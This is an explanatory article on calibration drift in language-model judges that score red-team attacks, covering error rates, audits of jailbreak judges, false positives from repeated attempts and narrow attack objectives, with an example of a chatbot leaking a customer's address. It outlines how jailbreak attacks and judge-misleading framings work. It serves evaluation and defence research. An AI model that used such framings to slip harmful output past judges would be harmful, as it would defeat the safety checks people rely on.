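# Reducing calibration drift in LLM judges: specific objectives, bespoke rubrics, discrete scores and structured reasoning

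## What a model judge measures, and what calibration drift means

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI model to find its failures before someone malicious does. A red-team evaluation can produce thousands of responses from the model under test, called the target model. Evaluators now mostly use a second language model, called the judge, to decide whether each attack worked. The judge reads the target's responses and gives each one a score or a label. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and evaluators use it to compare attacks and to compare targets.

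A model judge can give the same behaviour a different score when testers switch to another attack or target, when a provider updates the judge, or when somebody rewrites its instructions. Evaluators try to limit this calibration drift by choosing attack objectives narrow enough to check, writing a rubric for each objective, allowing only a few discrete scores, and requiring the judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a score.

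Suppose an online shop's chatbot has a customer's home address, and a tester poses as a stranger to try to make the chatbot reveal it. The example is harmless but realistic. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists leakage of sensitive information among the problem areas in a joint exercise by government AI institutes on testing AI agents.

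### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A judge needs an attack objective (the outcome the tester wants from the target), a transcript of the exchange, a rubric (the written criteria it has to apply) and an output format. A simple template can combine these. *Model Grading*, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) manual for the grading tools in its evaluation software, Inspect, describes a template with slots for the question, the target's answer, a criterion and the grading instructions. In the address case, the criterion might be that the attempt succeeds if the response states the customer's street and house number. The evaluator can supply a different criterion for each test item or write a single one into the template. Under the default instructions, the judge must reason first and finish with a letter, C for correct or I for incorrect. An optional setting adds partial credit,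 which the software converts to 0.5.

The statistics use only the judge's letter grade. The software searches the judge's text for the last grade in the expected form, and if it finds none, it leaves the response out of the count. In a worked example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, one of four responses is graded correct, one is graded incorrect, one runs into a software error, and one gets a verdict that the software cannot read. The accuracy is 0.5, computed from two responses. A judge can therefore change a result without giving any wrong grades if its output is unreadable on the difficult cases. UK AISI calls the judge "part of the measurement instrument", and the same is true of the template and the parser.

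A judge can grade a single response or compare several. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey (Li, Jiang et al., 2024), writes the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates it reads and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. Red-team judging mostly uses the simplest form, one candidate and one score, because the tester wants to know whether the assistant leaked the address, not which of two responses leaked more of it.

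What the score measures depends on how the evaluator defines success. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges on red-team responses, rated each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated everything from 3 upwards as harmful. They rated the target's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. By that standard, an assistant that confidently gives the stranger a wrong address fails the test, though it arguably passes if the standard is actual harm to the customer. Both standards are defensible, but a judge that applies one will disagree with people who apply the other, and no statistic will show that they disagree because their definitions differ.

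Model judges are used in place of people mostly because of cost and speed, which RAND, the policy research organisation, names as the constraints on expert grading. Some attacks sample up to 10,000 responses to a single request. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers and hired labellers rated 6,642 responses, all of which an automatic judge had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured a cost of $0.00156 per call to a strong judge for short items of about 600 tokens, so 10,000 verdicts would cost about $16. Long transcripts and long reasoning cost more, but still much less than a team of experts.

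Repeatability is the other reason to use a model judge, but it is a weaker reason than it appears. By default, Inspect leaves the judge at its provider's settings, which often include some randomness, so grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises international guidance that evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods they used. The guidance excludes red-team testing, but the same advice applies there.

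### Agreement with human labellers

Evaluators check a judge against human reference labels, which are scores that people gave to a sample of the same responses. For yes-or-no verdicts, the true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge marks as successes. Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are right. It depends on how often attacks succeed, so it can fall when the target becomes safer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

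Plain percentage agreement flatters a judge when successes are rare. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a judge that answers "failed" every time agrees with people on 90% of responses. Three statistics correct for this in different ways:

- Cohen's kappa takes the agreement between two raters, subtracts what chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the largest excess possible. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is what the judge that always answers "failed" would get.
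- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat a confusion of 0 with 1 as worse than a confusion of 0 with 0.5.
- The intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and noise.

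These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes that comparison on two datasets of non-adversarial responses. On PandaLM, a set of paired comparisons, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 against a human ceiling of 0.920, which leaves clear room for improvement. On Judge's Verdict, a set of answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.620 and humans only 0.562, so the judge's score is about as good as the labels allow. The same score on PandaLM would fall short of the human ceiling.

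High agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a verdict to stay the same after an edit that preserves the relevant meaning and to change after a small edit that alters it. In the address case, the verdict should change if the house number does, but not if only the tone becomes more polite. Judges matched for high stability scored 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second. Such judges will agree with themselves, and quite possibly with one another, while missing changes that should alter their verdicts.

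### Two senses of calibration

In statistics, calibration is a property of probabilities. A judge that gives each response a probability of success is calibrated in the strict sense if, for example, 70% of the responses to which it gives 0.7 are successes. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) write in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that a perfectly calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is right about nine times in ten. The usual check is a reliability diagram. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a version for judges that sorts the scores into bins and plots the average calibrated score in each bin against the average of the trusted labels, so that points on the diagonal indicate good calibration.

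Most red-team judges do not output probabilities. A 0.5 on a three-valued scale (none, partial or full achievement of the objective) means that the assistant gave away part of the address, not that there is a 50% chance it gave away all of it. For such judges, people use "calibration" more loosely to mean how the judge's scores correspond to those human labellers would give, and this section uses the word that way. For a yes-or-no judge, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) describe this correspondence completely. Calibration drift is a change in the correspondence, so that the same behaviour no longer gets the same score.

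Drift differs from both constant error and random noise. A judge that always wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks, whatever the target, is biased but usable, because anyone who knows the size of the bias can correct for it. Random noise can look like drift in a small sample. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three judges pick the best of five answers to benchmark questions and repeated the exercise 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00. Anyone who had run the comparison only twice, a month apart, might have concluded that a judge had changed.

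### How judge errors enter the reported rate

A reported success has one of two origins. Either the attack worked and the judge noticed, or the attack failed and the judge erred. If p is the true success rate, then

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation for judges in general. It builds on a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is in a population from an imperfect test. The correction inverts the formula to estimate the true rate from the observed one.

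Suppose the tester makes 1,000 attempts to get the address and 100 of them really succeed, so p = 0.10. The judge catches 90% of the successes (TPR = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of the failures (FPR = 0.05). The observed attack success rate is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135. If the FPR then drifts to 0.15 and nothing else changes, the observed rate becomes 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.225. It has risen by two thirds even though the assistant's behavior is the same.

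| 1,000 attempts, 100 real successes | FPR = 0.05 | FPR = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Failed attempts flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Observed success rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 40% |
| Raw agreement with the true labels | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The headline result now consists mostly of false alarms, but raw agreement does not reveal this. The judge still matches the true labels on 85.5% of responses, which sounds respectable, and an evaluator who tracked only that figure would see just a nine-point drop.

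Drift distorts the reported rate most for safe targets, because the false positive rate multiplies the failed attempts, and nearly all attempts on a well-defended assistant fail. At p = 0 the formula reduces to the FPR, so the reported rate for an assistant that never gave out the address would rise from 5% to 15%. Drift can also reverse the direction of a trend. If the shop improves its assistant and halves the true rate to 0.05 in the same month in which the FPR rises to 0.15, the reported rate still rises from 13.5% to 18.75%. Changes in the TPR have a much smaller effect in this range. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would lower the original 13.5% by only two points.

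Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above. For the judge that started with an FPR of 0.05, this threshold is one third. In most cases where a tester hopes to report a low rate, the observed rate is therefore too high.

Some evaluations count objectives rather than attempts, and treat an objective as achieved if any attempt gets a positive verdict. Each extra attempt therefore adds a chance of a false success. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 and independent errors, 20 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 64% of the time. Errors on similar responses are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 5%.

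### Where drift comes from

A fixed judge can come to agree less with the intended human policy because the responses it scores have changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" only for this case. The general name for the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the responses on which evaluators validated a judge and those on which they later use it. Distribution shift is inherent in red teaming because every new attack and every new target brings a new style of response.

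A judge's error rates can depend heavily on whose responses it reads. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a judge by TPR minus FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, it scored 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.094, barely better than guessing, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics the gap was smaller (0.516 against 0.397) and within the margin of error. These are exam answers rather than red-team transcripts, but only the answering model differed within each comparison. Applying the error rates measured on one model to the other would have caused a large error in biology, though perhaps not in mathematics.

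A change of judge model is also easy to miss, because providers may retire or update a model without notice (*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by giving the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three open-weight models. The size and direction of the change varied by model. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of constructed proposals but hardly differed on the wider pool. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score as its older version did.

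That last result shows why comparing averages is not enough. Zhang and Yang distinguish a shift of the whole scale, which recalibration can repair, from a change in the order of the items, which requires new scores, and from a loss of resolution, which recalibration cannot repair. The Mistral collapse also depended on the prompt and the task. It eased somewhat when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, and on code reviews the same model's scores still separated good from bad. A judge that passed its checks on one task may therefore need checking again on the next.

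Someone may also edit the rubric. An edit that preserves the meaning should not change the scores, but it often does. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels, kept each level's description, and converted the scores back afterwards; no judge it tested was completely unaffected. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or paraphrasing a rubric tends to change the scores more for methods that rely directly on its raw wording. Judges can also fail to respond when an edit does change the meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 health conversations, so every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

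Finally, the human standard can change. The shop may decide that the name of the customer's town now counts as a leak, and a judge that was right before will then be wrong. Standards also shift without any deliberate decision. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade model outputs and saw them revise their criteria while grading, sometimes returning to change earlier grades. They called this "criteria drift" because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

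It is hard to tell how much of this is a real change of standard and how much is noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was moderate, at 0.586, so individual raters clearly wavered. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the group became more generous. Labellers of narrow objectives may well be steadier, because the quality of a research idea is vaguer than whether a response contains a house number.

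A rise in the reported rate could come from a leakier assistant, a new version of the judge or an edited prompt, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Li distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the assistant by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. The assistant can't affect those items, so a change in their scores means the judge has changed.

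### Four constraints on the judging task

Evaluators control the task they give the judge, but not whether a provider replaces a model or attackers change their style. Each of the four constraints on that task leaves the judge less room for interpretation.

A narrow attack objective is meant to reduce vagueness about what counts as a success, for example by replacing "the assistant is careless with customer data" with "the assistant tells the stranger the customer's street and house number". A bespoke rubric, written for that objective alone, specifies how to score an old address or the name of the town, which a judge using a general rubric about harmful content would have to decide case by case. A three-valued score (0 for no part of the address, 0.5 for the street alone and 1 for street and number) addresses the instability of fine scales, on which neither judges nor people can reliably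 say what separates a 6 from a 7. Structured reasoning requires the judge to quote the words that reveal the address and work through the rubric before it gives a score, which is meant to reduce verdicts based on tone, length or a first impression.

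## How judges go wrong on red-team transcripts

Judges have often looked reliable when researchers checked them against a fixed set of labelled responses. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), compared six judges with human labels on 300 prompts and their responses. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, a model fine-tuned to recognise harmful responses, agreed only 78.3% of the time, largely because it flagged many of the 100 benign examples as harmful.

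Red-team transcripts are harder to judge. An attack can leave the target's response garbled or framed as fiction, and some targets appear to comply without providing anything useful. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that judges can do much worse on such responses, though how much worse depends heavily on which responses people chose to label.

### An audit of four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attacks on four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, using 100 harmful requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set. Direct prompting repeats the plain request. GCG and PAIR search for a more effective prompt, GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to guide its search, and Best-of-N relies on a very large number of attempts. The four judges, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, were all specialised safety models.

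The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-item quiz, to rate another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments, they agreed with the harmful-or-harmless ratings 95% of the time.

The researchers used these labels to build a set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and target, so random guessing would be right half the time. Three of the four judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 58% on responses from Gemma 27B but only 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B.

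Such figures could come from a badly placed cut-off between failure and success, or from poor ranking of the responses. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures ranking independently of the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, which is too low for a different cut-off to fix. Averaging the scores of several judges did not help much either, since the averages showed no clear correlation with the human ratings from 1 to 5.

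Nor did agreement among the judges mean that they were right. The researchers measured agreement on each response as one minus the entropy of the votes:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call the response harmful. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

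For each judge, the researchers also picked out the responses that the other three judges all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, each judge would do about as well on these responses as on the rest. Instead, three of the four judges, whose overall accuracies were 51% to 59%, fell to between 17% and 30%. The researchers built a test set for future judges from 971 responses that at most one judge got right, and released a companion set, ReliableBench, of requests that judges handle better.

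The paper is inconsistent in three places. The abstract gives the number of labels as 6,642 and the list of contributions gives it as 6,442; the two batches add up to 6,642. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy over all requests as both 57% and 53%. It also describes PAIR first as an attack that uses feedback from a judge and later as one that does not. This matters because the researchers treat PAIR as one of the attacks that could not have learned to exploit a judge.

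The paper's most consequential error is swapping the percentages of harmful and harmless responses. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the shares as 78% and 22%. It also says that responses become rarer as the ratings rise from 1 to 5, which supports the counts. StrongREJECT, another judge, had flagged all of these responses as harmful, so its precision on this mix of attacks was about 22%, not 78%.

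### How far the near-chance results reach

The audit sampled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in the sample. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, and the other four were likely to have trouble with these responses too. Their accuracy on this sample therefore does not indicate their accuracy on ordinary refusals, which make up most of a well-defended target's output. The sample also omits successful attacks that StrongREJECT missed, so readers cannot use it to calculate how many successes the judges catch overall.

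A judge can be close to guessing on responses that look like successes and still agree with people on most responses overall. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain failures and 100 look like successes. A judge that is right on 98% of the plain failures and 55% of the apparent successes is right on 937 responses, or 93.7%. Its errors on the plain failures still matter, but the reported success rate depends most on how it scores the 100 apparent successes.

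The HarmBench classifier's results depend heavily on the choice of sample. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested it on the 596 responses in HarmBench's own validation set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested it on 400 responses from the JailbreakQR dataset.

| Responses | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | 90.1% |
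| JailbreakQR (Mu) | 88.3% |
| Comparison set with 100 benign examples (*JailbreakBench*) | 78.3% |
| Flagged responses to direct prompting, Gemma 27B (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 58% |
| Flagged responses to direct prompting, Llama 3.1 8B (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 45% |

Judges can still do better than guessing when there are no refusals. Mu also compared six evaluation methods on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them explicit refusals, and the best method agreed with people on 95.2%. Precision was a bigger problem than accuracy. A judge with the JailbreakBench prompt was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was 64.7%. It marked about 85 responses as successes, and about 30 of those were failures. Each of Mu's two datasets came from the developers of one of the six methods, so the absolute figures may be somewhat too high.

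Some of the disagreement in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may also come from differing definitions. The human labellers rated willingness to comply, whereas the HarmBench classifier looks for an actual instance of the harmful behaviour. These two standards might reasonably lead to different verdicts on a response that tells the stranger "I can look that up for you, though you should respect the customer's privacy" and then gives only the town.

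Many evaluators would now choose a current general model with a bespoke rubric as their judge, but the audit did not test one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used such a judge to compare the safeguards of leading models. They had GPT-5.4-mini score each response for compliance, for relevance and against a rubric for that request, and counted a success only if all three scores passed a threshold. On 600 attempts, the system agreed with human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

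These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy a little, because the researchers re-examined the human labels only where they disagreed with the judge. The drift also persisted, with the judge missing 33% of real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half of the attacks in each field succeeded and the judge raised no false alarms, it would report success rates of about 34% in biology and 44% in cybersecurity.

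### How repeated attempts accumulate false positives

If a single flagged response is enough for an objective to count as achieved, and the judge wrongly flags each failure with probability f independently of the others, the probability of at least one false success in N failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the shop's assistant never gives out the address but the judge mistakes one failed attempt in a hundred for a success (f = 0.01), the judge will still report at least one leak in 63% of runs of 100 attempts (N = 100). Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts per request, where an error rate of one in ten thousand has the same effect. Keeping the probability below 5% would require f to stay below about 0.0005 for 100 attempts and 0.000005 for 10,000. A few hundred human labels are too few to verify rates that low.

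Attacks that make different numbers of attempts are therefore hard to compare. With the same judge and rubric, an attack that makes one attempt per objective has a 1% risk of a false success on each objective, and one that makes 100 has a 63% risk, so the second would look far stronger even if neither ever worked.

Real errors cluster on particular objectives, which weakens the effect. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 10% of failed attempts as successes on one objective in ten and makes no errors on the rest. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts per objective, only about 10% of objectives show a false success. Wording those few objectives more carefully might remove many of these errors.

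*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false positives by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. Several rates fell sharply, and in the paper's leading example, Best-of-N dropped from the highest rate of any attack to the lowest. The researchers also found that people did not consistently rate responses as more harmful as the attacks kept optimising their prompts. This last result is weaker than it sounds because StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals, and an attack may succeed mainly by turning refusals into answers.

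Multiplying by precision assumes that each objective has only one flagged response. If an objective has n flagged responses and each is genuine with probability π, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is genuine is 1 − (1 − π)^n. At the 22% precision in the audit's sample, this probability is 22% for one flagged response, 71% for five and 92% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

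*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), which shares an author with the audit, used this kind of correction and found much smaller drops. Two people checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Precision was 59% when the target gave one response and 54% in the riskiest cases, where only one of many samples was flagged. Yet for GCG against Gemma 3 1B, the success rate over 50 samples fell only from 73% to 70%, because most successful runs contained several flagged responses. The rate for single responses fell from 25% to 20%, which implies a precision of about 79%. At the stated precision of 59%, it would have fallen to 15%.

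How errors cluster determines which correction is more accurate. Five flagged responses are much better evidence than one if false positives are scattered at random, but they may be the same mistake five times if the judge misreads a particular request every time. This seems to happen, since all four judges were consistently wrong on some requests.

### One set of responses, several success rates

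Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general models, each given a short yes-or-no question about whether the response complied. People had marked about 45% of the 596 responses as successes. The last column below is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share marked as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
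| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same attacks on the same targets could have a success rate of 53% or 3%. The classifier flags too many responses, and multiplying its 53% by its precision gives 44%, close to the human figure. The same correction makes the general models' estimates worse. Qwen2.5-7B is usually right when it flags a response, but it misses more than four in five successful attacks, so lowering its 8% moves the estimate further below the true rate.

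This is not a fair test of general models as judges. Gao used one short, untuned prompt, showed the judges only the first 512 tokens of each response, and took the first word of each judge's answer as its verdict. The general models were small and are now old, while the HarmBench classifier was tested on data from its own benchmark. The low recall may be due as much to the short prompt as to the models.

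Newer models still have this problem, at least at small sizes. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, gave the same judging prompt to Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B. The reported success rate for one attack ranged from 6% to 88%, depending only on which model was the judge. In one of their examples, the target received a request for help with misusing other people's devices. It opened with "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a break-in to one's own cryptocurrency wallet. The judge marked the attack as a success, although the response was off topic and, if anything, useful for defense.

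Ready-made testing tools have a similar weakness. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 attack categories against three targets and scored each of the roughly 23,000 responses with both Garak's own detectors and a judge built on Grok 4.1. They called a category unstable if the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of its responses. Twenty-two of the 25 categories were unstable, and in six the methods disagreed on more than half of the responses.

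The headline figure should be read with some caution because the experiment mainly compares keyword matching with a language model, and because five per cent is a low threshold. Most of Garak's detectors (82%) apply fixed rules, such as searching for a refusal phrase.

The Grok judge's performance across different attacks, using a single general rubric, is more relevant to calibration drift. Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce reference labels for the unstable categories. The Grok judge matched them 89% of the time overall and on every response in two categories, but on only 73.7% of responses to encoded prompts and 59.5% in a category about controversial topics. Errors in the reference labels may explain part of that gap. GPT-5.2 agreed with one human labeller on 93% of 200 responses, and half of its 14 mistakes were in the encoded-prompt and controversial-topic categories.

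Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported success rate could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case, not a confidence interval. It is the share of responses on which the judge and the reference disagree, and the error would be that large only if every disagreement shifted the rate the same way.

### The effect of response style

In all of these comparisons, the content of the responses varies with the attack or the target. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) held the content fixed and changed only the style. They took 100 responses from the JailbreakBench comparison set, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

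The judges did worst on the story versions. The HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging 18% of the harmless stories, compared with 12% of the originals. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful responses, and the largest change was 12 responses.

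On this half-harmful set, the HarmBench classifier would give a success rate of 55% for the original responses and 39% for the stories, though the content is the same. Attacks that ask for fiction tend to get it, so a judge with this weakness would understate their success relative to attacks that produce lists. Such a judge could also make a target with a more literary style look safer than it is.

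These four judges were specialised classifiers. General models may react differently, but they are unlikely to be immune. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a testing tool from RAND, reports that none of the four judges it tested was reliable on all four benchmarks, and that changes in formatting, phrasing or length could cause errors. Eiras et al. and Gao also found that people can deliberately mislead judges by adding text while leaving the harmful content in place.

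### Which weaknesses instructions could treat

A judge's instructions can substantially change its verdicts. Mu gave five of the six methods the same general model as judge, so their differences came from the method. On the set without refusals, JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, was 95.2% accurate. StrongREJECT's rubric reached 93.0%, and the JailbreakBench prompt, which asks for one overall verdict, 85.5%. Davis and colleagues replaced the single verdict with several narrow comparisons and cut the spread between judge models on the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12. Most of their method's remaining errors are successful attacks that it missed.

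Neither study tested every error described above, so what follows is partly inference. A prompt or rubric could plausibly treat these weaknesses:

- The judge gives credit for a willing tone. It can be told to disregard openings such as "Certainly" and to look for the street and house number.
- The judge accepts an answer to a different question, which is harder to do when the rubric names the information that has to appear.
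- The judge and the human labellers define success differently. A rubric can settle whether a wrong address counts, or a partial one, before anyone scores a response.
- One general rubric fits some attacks better than others. Erez and colleagues suggest separate judge prompts for separate attacks.
- A bare yes-or-no question produces low recall. Fuller criteria may help, though a very small model may be unable to apply them.
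- Style affects the verdict. Having the judge list the facts in a response before scoring it might reduce this, but the evidence for the effect comes mostly from classifiers that take no such instructions.

Other weaknesses lie largely outside the reach of instructions:

- False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. A better rubric can lower f, but at 10,000 attempts hardly any achievable f is low enough.
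- The judge may lack the expert knowledge to recognise a correct answer in a technical field, and a rubric supplies only the part of that knowledge that its writer thought to include.
- Different judge models can apply the same prompt differently. Narrower questions shrink the gap without closing it, which is one reason evaluators also use panels of judges and statistical corrections.
- A person who sets out to mislead the judge can adapt to whatever its instructions are.

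## Attack objectives narrow enough to check

Suppose the tester of the shop's assistant sets the attack objective as "leak private information", and the assistant tells the stranger which town the customer lives in. The judge has to decide whether a town is private information before it can score the response, and the objective doesn't define the term. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem wherever models apply rubrics, since a model has to pick one reading when a key term has several legitimate ones. Its example is OpenAI's rubric for political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions understand differently. Another judge may pick a different reading, and so may the same judge when a response is friendlier or written as a story.

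Researchers often leave the judge to decide what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave none, and 18 left the definition to the evaluating model. Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators from this literature on the same 1,040 responses to one attack. All eight rejected 918 of the responses and all eight accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human labeller had marked as successes.

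These disagreements reversed a comparison between two targets. The human labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those were requests for misinformation such as fake news. "Fake news" is a vague objective. When Llama 3 answered one such request with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged the story as violent and two others accepted it as parody.

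A narrower objective would not have fixed everything. The moderation tool reads only the response, not the objective, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels also came from a single person. But a vague objective causes a problem that better judges can't solve. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until somebody has defined success.

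### Rewriting the address objective

A narrow objective specifies an outcome a reader can look for in the transcript. In the address case, "leak private information" becomes "state the street address to the stranger". The table shows how each wording applies to some awkward responses.

| What the assistant does | "Leak private information" | "State the street address to the stranger" |
|---|---|---|
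| Offers to help, then gives no details | Disputed | Failure |
| Names only the customer's town | Disputed | Failure |
| Puts the real address in a short story | Disputed | Success |
| Gives the customer's phone number | Success on most readings | Failure |
| Invents an address | Disputed | Failure, if the judge knows the real one |
| Gives the street without the house number | Disputed | Disputed |
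| Gives the customer's previous address | Disputed | Disputed |
| Confirms an address that the stranger guessed | Disputed | Disputed |

The new wording settles the cases of the empty offer, the town and the short story. The remaining disputes are about exactly where the boundary lies, and the tester can resolve them by adding a few words ("current", "including the house number") or writing a rubric. The invented address is a different problem, because no wording helps a judge that lacks the customer's real address. Similarly, Wan and colleagues' labeller could tell whether a piece of code would work but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The drawback of the narrow wording is that the score doesn't record the phone number case, where the assistant has done something plainly wrong.

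*Writing custom cases*, a guide to Strands Agents' toolkit for red-teaming AI agents, recommends giving the attacker a goal like "reveal another user's balance" rather than "leak data". Its examples of good success criteria include an agent issuing a refund of more than $1,000, and its example of a weak one is "The agent is harmful".

The guide also suggests putting a unique string in the agent's instructions and counting the attack as successful if the string appears in a response. A simple text search can check for the string, which avoids judge drift because no judge is needed. The guide calls the string's appearance unambiguous proof of a leak, but its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the search would miss a response that reveals half of the string or describes it in words. A search for the address "12 Mill Lane" would likewise miss "number twelve, on Mill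 Lane". A judge is still useful for outcomes that are definite but can be worded in many ways.

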